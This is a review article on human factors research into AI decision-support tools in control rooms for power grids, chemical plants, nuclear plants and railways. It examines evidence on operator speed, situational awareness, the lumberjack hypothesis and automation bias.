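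During Koster's visit, a line's loading rose to 110%. The senior operator began preparing a backup plan and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. At 120% the alarms came in. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough, and redispatch would take too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This relieved the line but left that section without a backup if something else failed. He then arranged redispatch with two producers. Afterwards he compared declared production with live measurements and found the cause, a facility that had declared 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

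He noticed the problem because he was watching the live grid, and he solved it with an arrangement that GridOptions would probably not have offered. The software discards any arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. That rule is reasonable for planning the next day, but it gives operators who mostly choose from the tool's list little practice with emergency measures like this one.

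The tool's summaries can also draw attention away from detail. If one line is predicted to reach 108% at 8:00 and another 104%, the main table shows only the higher figure for that hour. Operators must open the detailed table to see the second line. Koster makes a similar point about the whole chain of software, in which each program simplifies another's output. This speeds up planning but distances operators from the data they need to check it. The operators Koster watched could read a dense map of the grid at a glance. If they consulted it less often, they might lose some of the running knowledge that Bainbridge thought monitoring alone could not maintain. Nobody has measured whether this is happening at TenneT.

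### Advice that flows one way

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), which one of GridOptions' developers co-wrote, mainly criticizes the tool for not letting operators guide its advice. An operator can sort and filter the plans, but cannot tell the software to keep one substation as it is and search again, or ask whether a plan made for one weather forecast would still work under another. The operators' complaints to Koster were more practical. They said that forecasts were out of date and incomplete, that they did not explain why a problem would occur, and that checking them meant searching several separate systems.

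Koster and colleagues propose an interface that works differently as the time to act approaches. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator would explore several possible futures without committing to a plan. During the day, the operator would lock in the parts of a plan that seemed sound and ask for more options built around them. In real time, the operator would limit the search to one region and require an answer within five minutes. This might keep operators more involved, since they would have to form their own view of the problem before asking for a solution. It would also give them more to do. The paper presents a prototype but does not test whether it helps operators understand or decide better.

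Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected operators' objections more directly in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. They showed operators proposed switching arrangements and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules for future software. Operators' knowledge therefore enters the tool through its developers, not during a shift. If the software then offers fewer obviously unusable plans, operators could also get less practice at rejecting them.

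### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Congestion is common in this part of the Dutch grid, and Koster saw several cases in eight hours. Other predictive tools look for rare events, so most of their warnings will be false even if the tools are accurate.

Suppose a tool checks for a fault every five minutes, and a real fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The tool detects 95% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, which take a little under a year, a fault is present 100 times. The tool warns of 95 and misses five. It also gives false alarms in 2% of the remaining 99,900 checks, which is 1,998. The operator therefore receives 2,093 warnings, about six a day, of which 95 are real. That is 4.5%, or about one in 22. In general, if p is the share of checks with a real fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

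share of warnings that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This tool detects 95% of faults, but nearly all the warnings operators receive are false. Catching all 100 faults would raise the share of real warnings only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the tool warns, but it will then usually miss more faults. A better forecasting method can ease this trade-off. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a probabilistic congestion forecast that misses fewer events at the same false-alarm rate.

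The operator's trust should also depend on how common the event is. If a real problem were present in one check out of ten, the same tool's warnings would be right 84% of the time. Experience with a congestion forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust a warning of a rare equipment failure, even if both tools are equally accurate.

When the tool gives no warning, the chance that a fault is present is only about one in 20,000, so an operator who assumes there is none will almost always be right. That makes the five missed faults hard to catch, because nothing prompts the operator to look for them.

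If a second, equally accurate source confirms a warning, the chance that the fault is real rises from 4.5% to 69%, but only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software that showed the 70 MW facility producing nothing, so the two may agree because of the same error.

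## Does AI advice speed operators up at the cost of understanding?

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tried to measure how well people understand a process while AI advises them, which the GridOptions study had not done. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, some with AI advice and some without. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reported that people with the advice acted faster but scored lower on one test of situational awareness, perhaps because they relied on the advice too much. The gain in speed is clear for simple faults, though much of it may come from an earlier warning. The loss of awareness is less certain, because the researchers did not question the two groups in the same way.

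### From a suspicious reading to a recommended setting

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. As a pump draws methanol out of a storage tank, nitrogen flows in to keep the pressure up. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls and the tank can eventually implode.

The tool diagnoses faults with an influence diagram, a network of linked probabilities that also contains the possible actions and the cost of each outcome. The team derived many of the probabilities from the physics of the tank. To find a fault, the software checks whether the readings make sense together. For two readings, a and b, it calculates

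conflict = log( P(a) × P(b) / P(a and b) )

Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 9% of the time, but they occur together only 1% of the time because automatic control normally keeps the flow up. The conflict is log(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2, and any value above zero counts as a sign of trouble. The software then recalculates the conflict assuming a particular fault, such as a failed controller, and reports that fault if the conflict disappears.

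Next, it works out what could happen in each of the following ten minutes and compares the actions by expected cost. The team put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so an action that leaves a 2% chance of an explosion has an expected cost of $20,000, and one that leaves a 0.1% chance has an expected cost of $1,000. For the failed controller, the software recommends switching to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour.

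An operator has to enter one number, not a range, so a second program picks a value, in this case 5.6. This program has learned by trial and error to keep readings near their targets, and nobody can easily inspect how it reaches its answer. The team therefore added a check that shows the operator the program's value only if it lies within the recommended range. The operator sees 5.6, but would have seen only the range if the program had picked 8.

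The check protects the operator from a strange value but not from a wrong diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis can produce a wrong range. In one of the test faults, the main nitrogen supply fails and the tool first diagnoses a controller fault. It corrects the diagnosis ten seconds later because the flow has not recovered.

### Three faults, with and without advice

The 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All had colour-coded alarms and written procedures on a screen. The 25 in the tool group also had a box showing the AI's diagnosis and recommended steps, while the other 23 did not. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding AI advice to ordinary procedures, which the tool group could still use if they preferred.

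In the first scenario, the tank's pressure controller failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller failed and nobody could fix it from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and then keep the reactor from overheating while a flood of alarms came in. Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so they had the most practice by the third, which was also the hardest.

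Mietkiewicz and colleagues recorded how long participants took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual (reaction time) and to take the main corrective action (response time). They had usable data from 21 people in each group.

| Mean time in seconds | Without tool | With tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction | 276 | 107 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 1, response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
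| Scenario 2, reaction | 267 | 63 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 2, response | 361 | 155 | below 0.005 |
| Scenario 3, reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Scenario 3, response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The tool group reacted nearly three minutes sooner in the first scenario and more than three minutes sooner in the second. In both scenarios, the standard deviation of the tool group's reaction times was larger than the mean, which suggests that many people acted almost at once while a few took much longer.

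### A head start

These times were measured from the start of the fault rather than from the alarm. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the same experiment, reports that the fault began 60 seconds into each session and that the tool detected it early. Participants without the tool could have spotted the problem on a trend graph, but nothing prompted them to act until an alarm sounded. Some of the three minutes is therefore time when only the group with the tool knew about the fault.

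An early warning is still a benefit. In both tank scenarios, the tool group had fewer alarms to deal with, probably because they acted before the problem spread. But a simple alarm that sounded as early as the tool's warning, without recommending anything, might have saved much of the time that the tool did. The experiment had no group with such an alarm, so it cannot show how much the advice itself contributed.

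Mietkiewicz and colleagues also reported better "overall performance" with the tool in the first two scenarios. This is largely another measure of speed, because they graded people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm and counted the fastest quarter as "optimal". Amazu and colleagues compared actual failures, such as ending a tank scenario with the plant shut down. They found no significant difference in error rate between the two groups in any scenario. In the second scenario, however, the tool group had less severe outcomes (p = 0.004) and chose settings closer to those in the written procedure. The tool helped people fix simple faults sooner, but there is no clear evidence that it helped more of them succeed.

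The tool may even have done some harm in the third scenario. Amazu and colleagues define response time in that scenario as how long the participant kept the situation under control, up to 1,080 seconds. If the 2024 figures follow the same definition, the tool group's shorter time, 680 seconds against 788, is the worse result. The difference was not significant, but it is a reason not to count the last row of the table as another gain in speed.

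### What the awareness scores measured

The researchers measured awareness with SPAM questions during each scenario and a SART questionnaire afterwards. None of the ten SART ratings differed significantly between the groups. The overall SPAM score was significantly lower with the tool (p below 0.005), as were the monitoring and intervention scores. The planning score was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.14 on one test and 0.09 on another).

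The researchers scored people's spoken answers to a set of questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists them. For monitoring, people without the AI tool had to choose which of two alarms to check first and explain why, while people with it were asked, "What is the AI decision support system about?" For planning, people without the tool explained why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do, while people with it described its suggestion and said whether it was clear what they should do and why.

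A participant could understand the tank perfectly but describe the software poorly, or repeat the software's suggestion without understanding the tank. The two groups' monitoring scores therefore measure different things, and so do their planning scores.

After acting, all participants had to answer the same intervention question by saying what would now change in the plant and why. This tested projection, and the tool group did significantly worse (p < 0.005). The result is the experiment's best evidence for a loss of awareness. It makes sense because the tool had already predicted the effects and chosen a setting, so someone who typed in 5.6 because the screen recommended it had less reason to work out what it would do.

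Differences in timing between the groups weaken even this comparison. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that people with the tool got their first question as early as the second minute, well before many of the others. If their later questions also came sooner, they had spent less time with the fault when they had to explain it. The researchers who scored the answers also knew who had the tool, because they asked the two groups different questions, and they may have expected lower awareness in the group with the tool. Asking both groups the same questions at matched times, and having someone who did not know the groups score the transcripts, would remove most of these doubts.

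### Over-reliance, or less need to look?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the lower SPAM scores could reflect over-reliance on the tool. They argue that people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation. Alternatively, the tool group may have known less about the alarms because they had less need to look at them. They had already started to fix the fault, and fewer alarms came in.

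In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that, within the tool group, people whose settings were closer to the AI's recommendations tended to have higher SPAM scores, as did those who more often pressed the button to acknowledge its advice. This is weak evidence against over-reliance as the cause, since over-reliance should have left the people who followed the advice most closely with the lowest awareness. The team tested many correlations and applied a stricter threshold to allow for that, and they do not list this one among the results that passed. The wording of the questions could also have produced it, since people who had paid attention to the advice would find questions about it easier to answer.

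The evidence on where people looked is mixed. Eye-tracking maps show that people with the tool focused on the suggestion box during critical alarms. In the 2025 analysis by Amazu and colleagues, people with the tool did not open significantly fewer detailed plant displays than people without it in any scenario. They opened fewer written procedures in the first scenario, but not in the other two. They therefore seem to have read the procedures less, but it is not clear that they checked the plant less.

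The observers' notes make over-reliance seem even less likely to be the full explanation. Amazu and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt* that many people in the tool group relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others turned to it only when they realised they lacked time to follow the procedure. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Because the group average combines people who used the AI so differently, it reveals little about what happens to someone who depends on it.

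Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that situational awareness increased with the tool, but in their analysis and discussion they report that it decreased. Their data support the second statement, since average SPAM and SART scores were lower in the tool group.

The experiment provides some evidence that people with the tool were worse at explaining the effects of their own actions. It does not establish why, or show that they understood the cause of the fault less well. How much the difference matters in practice depends on whether the tool keeps working. Needing to look less is harmless while the advice is right, but it leaves the operator with less information if the advice stops.

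### Was the work any easier?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also concluded that the tool reduced workload, but overall scores on their main measure, the NASA Task Load Index, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 on one test and 0.21 on another). The index is a questionnaire with ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with the tool (p = 0.04 and 0.02). People can find a task less frustrating without finding it less demanding, and with six ratings to compare, one result of this size could be due to chance.

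The team's other evidence was a lower heart rate among people with the tool. That result was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), came from only 31 participants, and was not adjusted for differences in resting heart rate. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the analysis with 41 participants and adjusted for each person's baseline. The difference in heart rate was not significant (p = 0.148), and neither were the differences in skin temperature and skin conductance.

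After adjustment, the pupils of people with the tool were between 5% and 9% narrower during critical alarms than those of people without it, depending on the scenario (p = 0.003). The researchers took this as strong evidence of lower mental effort, but it is weaker than the p-value implies. They analysed about 91 pupil measurements from no more than 41 people as if each were independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. Pupils also narrow in brighter light, and the tool group spent more time looking at a different part of the screen, so screen brightness may explain some of the difference. The baseline was measured before the first critical alarm, so it could not correct for where people looked afterwards.

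The tool may well have made the work a little easier, but participants did not report a lower overall workload, and the one clear physical difference has another possible explanation.

### Paper, screen or AI

The comparison with and without the tool used only two of the four groups in the full experiment of 92 people. The first group had paper procedures and alarms that were all the same colour. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus the AI. Each group had one more feature than the last, so the researchers could look for the effect of each feature separately.

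In their 2025 analysis of data from 87 participants, Amazu and colleagues found that moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. People responded faster with the screen in the first scenario (p = 0.029) but not in the second or third. Adding the AI had much larger effects on speed in the first two scenarios. In the third, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

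Coloured alarms were the simplest feature and the only one with a significant effect on failure. Fewer people let the reactor overheat in the third scenario with coloured alarms than with plain ones (p = 0.034). This was one of about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so the result may be due to chance. But it is plausible that colour helped when many alarms went off at once, because the difficulty then is deciding which to attend to. The AI was best at diagnosing a single fault and recommending a setting, which matters most when there are few alarms.

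Advice from people also had limits in the third scenario. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none did so exclusively. Abbas and colleagues found that participants also strayed further from the AI's recommended settings in this scenario. The recommended temperature kept changing, and a person reading alarms and entering values by hand could not easily keep up, a problem that faster or better recommendations would not have solved.

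Participants' opinions of their support are weak evidence about the AI. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu and colleagues asked them to rate the written procedures out of 5. In the third scenario, the average rating was 3.48 for paper procedures with coloured alarms, 3.32 for on-screen procedures and 3.10 for on-screen procedures with AI, and the differences were not significant. The researchers concluded that adding AI does not interfere with other kinds of support. This is hard to reconcile with their observation elsewhere that some people found that the AI and the procedures conflicted.

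### Predicting who will fail

The same team asked whether a plant's own records could reveal that an operator is about to fail. Eye trackers and electrodes are impractical for daily work, but control systems already log alarms and operators' actions. Amazu and colleagues built their 2025 prediction model from measures such as reaction time, the number of alarms acknowledged and the number of displays opened. They used logistic regression, which turns such measures into a probability:

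P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is one measure, and each b is its weight in the model. The software added and removed measures one at a time and kept those that improved the prediction. The team then put these measures into a Bayesian network, which can still give an estimate when some data are missing.

Abbas and colleagues tried a different model on the third scenario. It assigned each second of the log to one of three hidden states whose meanings were not defined in advance. One state appeared only in the sessions of people who failed, often well before the failure, and the team reported an accuracy of 95.8%. But they identified this failure state by comparing the model's output with the known results, so the accuracy still needs to be confirmed on people whose results were not used to choose that state.

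Such models also have to deal with actions that can mean opposite things. Amazu and colleagues treat opening many displays as a possible sign of poor awareness, since one display is enough to fix the fault. But Abbas and colleagues found that people who thought it important to verify the AI's advice opened more displays. A model that learned to treat this as a warning sign could therefore flag operators who were checking the AI's advice.

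### From students to working operators

These six papers all analyse the same sessions, so their agreement on the gain in speed is not independent confirmation. Abbas and colleagues cite a similar result from a separate 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The students decided 25% faster and made 25% fewer errors. That study did not measure situational awareness, and its participants, like those in the six papers, were students.

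The results could be different for experienced operators. The volunteers in the formaldehyde experiment had less than an hour of training on the plant, so those without the tool had to find and read an unfamiliar procedure. A working operator might know the right response by heart, in which case advice would save much less time. That operator would also be more likely to predict correctly what a new setting will do, whether the operator or the AI chose it.

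The experiment provides only weak, conflicting evidence about how experience affects operators' use of AI advice. Participants who considered themselves more familiar with control rooms tended to follow the AI more and rate it as more helpful. But among six people whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one with the most industry experience preferred the written procedures, and the one with the least preferred the AI. Both the "experienced" and "inexperienced" participants were mostly students rating themselves, so neither pattern is a good basis for predicting how a crew with years at the same plant would respond.

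For real control rooms, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the ordinary procedures when there is time and the AI tool when there is not. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues go further, recommending that suggestions stay hidden until operators ask for them, so that they rely on their own judgement first. This might preserve understanding, but hiding everything would also remove the early warning, which may account for much of the time saved. A tool could instead warn immediately that the nitrogen flow looks wrong, but withhold its diagnosis and recommended setting until the operator has formed a view. None of the four groups worked that way, so the experiment doesn't show whether operators would keep most of the speed and lose less of the understanding.

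## Does more automation leave operators worse off when it fails?

The AI in the formaldehyde experiment gave advice throughout, so participants never had to work without it. Bainbridge's argument suggests that losing it would have hurt their performance. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, sets out the related "lumberjack" hypothesis, named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. It predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. When the automation fails, people who had more help should do worse than people who had less, because they have lost situational awareness.

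Suppose one crew has software that diagnoses a stuck valve on the gas tank, while another has software that also recommends which valve to close. The second crew should be quicker in routine work. But under the hypothesis, if both programs crash during a leak, the second crew will be slower because it has had less reason to think about the valves. A full test therefore has to measure the crews' performance in routine work and after the failure, as well as their awareness just before the failure.

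### Eighteen experiments, mostly on students

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

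τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T))

N is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, D the number in which it scored lower, and T the number of ties. If an experiment compares manual work with two degrees of automation, and the highest degree scores above the other two, which tie, then N = 3, C = 2, D = 0 and T = 1, so τ = 2/√6 = 0.82. τ is the same whether the automation saved two seconds or two minutes. The averages below therefore measure how consistently the results followed the predicted order, not how much people gained or lost.

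| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The gain in routine work is clear. The other results are weaker than they look because they come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for awareness. The p-value for workload seems to be a mistake, since the test statistic reported with it corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

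Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. In some of these experiments, researchers did not question participants about the situation. The team also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. This risks the circular reasoning that critics of the concept complain about.

The most relevant finding for decision support tools comes from six experiments that compared automation that informs or diagnoses with automation that also recommends or acts. In this comparison, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. If so, a tool that suggests remedies, as GridOptions does, carries more risk than a forecast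 alone. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The −0.90 correlation therefore justifies more research but is a weak basis for designing a control room.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two used military personnel on tasks outside their own jobs or only partly within them, one used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots. Three of the four contributed data on awareness, and the meta-analysis recorded no effect on it in any of them. It recorded a benefit under routine conditions only for the pilots. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the lack of real operators in complex settings was "an obvious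 drawback".

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis using data from a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. The Halden project had run the experiment in 2002 for other purposes. Eight crews of three used software that helped them carry out written procedures. The software had four settings, from manual to highly automated, and each crew worked through four versions of a scenario, one at each setting.

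Every version began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the large relief valves followed. One relief valve stuck open, and the software could not go on to the next step. The crew had to shut a separate block valve to stop the flow. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a steam leak or a failed cooling pump, then brought the relief system back into use, as did a later reactor trip. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

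Response times, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four settings. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Other work at the project gave them some support. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an earlier test of procedure software in a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software, although the slides later list them as licensed operators. Judging by the statistics, there were only six participants.

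In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers searched the recordings, performance scores and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected loss of performance was absent. The automation did most of the work in every session, so the experiment could not show whether crews would have coped better with less automation.

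### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault was in the plant, not the automation. The relief valve stuck, but the procedure software neither crashed nor gave wrong instructions. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew manage a plant fault, so finding no harm from it is little evidence of what happens when the assistant fails. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens in a 2024 critique, disagreed. She thought the fault represented many real automation failures, in which the software works as designed but meets a situation in the plant that it cannot handle. That fairly describes software stuck at a step it can't complete. But the nine experiments in the meta-analysis had made people take over a task that a machine had been doing for them, and closing the block valve does not seem to have been one of the software's tasks. The Halden experiment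 tested a realistic failure, but a different kind from those in the meta-analysis.

The awareness measure drew the most criticism. At the end of each scenario, the operators rated from 1 to 6 how important plant measurements had been. Researchers scored each rating on whether it agreed with those of process experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Unlike SAGAT, the ratings partly test general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that the operators might have worked out what had gone wrong by the end of the scenario, so their answers could not show what they had known when the valve stuck.

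Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the valve had caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They added that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure of attention to important parts of the displays, which had correlated with SACRI scores in two studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. They are also negative (−0.52 and −0.53), and Skraaning and Jamieson do not explain the sign. The objection still stands. The experiment did not establish whether crews with more automation knew more or less about the state of the plant.

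The experiment also did not measure routine performance, as Wickens and colleagues pointed out. The hypothesis describes a trade-off, so testing it requires measuring both sides.

Eight crews is also a very small sample. If each crew tries two settings, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the difference is larger than about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to this objection by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. Response time and task performance still did not differ significantly (p = 0.78 and 0.70), and they calculated the statistical power of the larger analysis as 0.94. This is their best answer to the criticisms, though statistical power always depends on the effect size the researchers assume.

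More scenarios do not help with surprise, however. Endsley doubted that the crews were caught off guard after the first stuck valve, since every later scenario had one too. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews kept varying in whether and when they found the solution, which shows that the task stayed hard but not that the crews were still surprised. When a tool that has worked for months fails, operators will usually have had no such practice.

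The operators' own ratings fitted the hypothesis. They reported poorer cooperation with the software and more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered and because people may simply dislike unfamiliar software. Those cautions are sensible, but the effects on both ratings were larger than the effect on awareness, which Jamieson and Skraaning emphasised. The degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings, compared with about 11% for awareness when calculated in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning give a figure of 30% for awareness, but it seems to refer to a straight-line trend across the four settings.

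Skraaning and Jamieson answered two of Endsley's other objections more convincingly. She thought the crews had no competing tasks to draw their attention away from the automation, but they had been handling several plant problems at once. She also argued that the overlapping confidence intervals for awareness cast doubt on the result. When the same crews try every setting, those intervals include differences between crews that the statistical test removes, so they can overlap even when the effect is real.

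The two sides also disagree about what would count against the hypothesis. Endsley regards it as a claim that more automation makes out-of-the-loop failures more likely, by an amount that depends on training, displays and competing work. On that reading, a single experiment that finds no effect does not refute it. She also argued that awareness can rise at high degrees of automation if operators have attention to spare, so the Halden result need not contradict the hypothesis. But if higher and lower awareness are both compatible with the hypothesis, researchers can test it only through performance after a failure, or by specifying beforehand when awareness should fall. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model makes a universal prediction, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or change it.

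For evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley examined 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58% of them as cases of reduced awareness or of pilots being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of an automated system, sometimes with terrible results. Whether more automation makes this more common can't be determined from the list, because it includes no flights on which automation prevented an accident or on which pilots with less automation made the same mistakes.

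### Signallers and a closed platform

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports another realistic test, this time with railway signallers, who set the routes that trains take. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked in a training simulator on their usual area and timetable, with three systems that British signallers already used. In the manual condition they set every route themselves. With the intermediate system, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. The most automated system used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains.

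Each session lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Mean result | Manual | Intermediate | Most automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
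| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Timetable score for the whole session | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Automation reduced workload before and after the closure, and signallers scored significantly higher with either automated system than when working by hand. The difference between the two automated systems was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better with the simpler one. Automation's benefit in routine operation fits the first half of the lumberjack hypothesis and was found among experts doing their own job.

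The platform closure raised workload most with the most automated system, by 1.9 points compared with 1.1 for each of the others. Signallers using that system had spent much of their time before the closure just watching. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the increase partly reflects the effort of getting back into the task and rebuilding awareness. That is plausible, but the signallers also had to place electronic reminders on signals to stop the system from sending trains the wrong way, because it could not be relied on to choose good routes around the platform. They used reminders far more with this system than with the others.

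The experiment did not test the second half of the hypothesis. The simulator gave only one score per session, so a good result before the closure could hide a poor one after it. Balfe and colleagues did not measure awareness, because they knew of no validated way to do so in signalling. The automation also did not break down, and it kept routing trains in the rest of the area. As at Halden, the trouble started in the system the operators were running, while their software stayed on.

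### An experiment that would settle it

More automation usually improves routine performance, both for students and for some working operators. The evidence that it makes people worse at taking over when it fails is weaker and comes mainly from experiments on students. The Halden study is a good reason not to assume that experienced crews suffer the same loss, but it can't rule it out. None of the realistic experiments both removed a support tool that working crews had come to depend on and measured their routine performance and what they knew about the plant.

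An experiment that did so would need at least two versions of one tool, one that diagnoses faults and one that also recommends what to do, and a group with neither. Building the second version on the first matters because degrees of automation are hard to rank in a real plant. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce experts' rankings of six scenarios from a 1998 experiment, they could get almost any order, depending on how they counted the automatic devices and the time each was active.

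In the experiment, licensed crews would use the tool for long enough to rely on it, while other work competed for their attention. Researchers would score their routine performance and question them about current readings, their causes and what was likely to happen next. The tool would then stop without warning during a fault it would normally handle, and the crew would have to finish handling it. Only the first failure would count, since crews would expect the next one. Each crew could therefore test only one version of the tool, so the experiment would need many crews. Detecting a large difference between two versions (0.8 standard deviations) with 80% power takes about 26 crews per version, and detecting a medium one (0.5) takes about 64, so several plants would have to take part.

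If crews that were used to recommendations knew less about the plant before the tool stopped and coped worse afterwards, the result would support the lumberjack hypothesis in a test it has not yet had. If they coped worse but knew just as much, the cause might be lost practice in choosing actions, and a display designed to improve awareness would probably not fix it. If that many crews showed no meaningful difference, Jamieson and Skraaning would be right, at least for that kind of plant and tool. The result would still apply only to a tool that visibly stops, because one that keeps running and recommends the wrong action gives the crew no such signal to take over.

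## Do operators notice when the advice is wrong?

Researchers have rarely tested whether working operators notice when a tool that is still running gives wrong advice. In the two studies closest to real control-room work, one on grid failures and one on emergency calls, people tended to ignore the tool rather than follow it blindly. The clearest evidence of advice misleading people comes mostly from studies of students.

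### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias can lead operators to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the tool gave no alert. For example, a tool that monitors a gas tank might report a stuck valve when the pressure sensor has actually drifted, and the operator closes the hand valve. Or the valve might really stick without an alert, and the operator takes the silence as reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, for instance by dismissing a real warning after a run of false ones.

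*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, the same approach SACRI uses to score awareness. The signal is an error by the tool, so catching one is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. Becoming more suspicious usually increases both. To get more hits without more false alarms, operators need better evidence or more skill at interpreting it.

People who resist wrong advice do not necessarily make better use of correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US Army cadets at West Point with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. The public showed automation bias in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no less reluctant to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in much more than training, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone. The only AI errors the experiment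 tested were wrong advice, not faults that the AI failed to mention.

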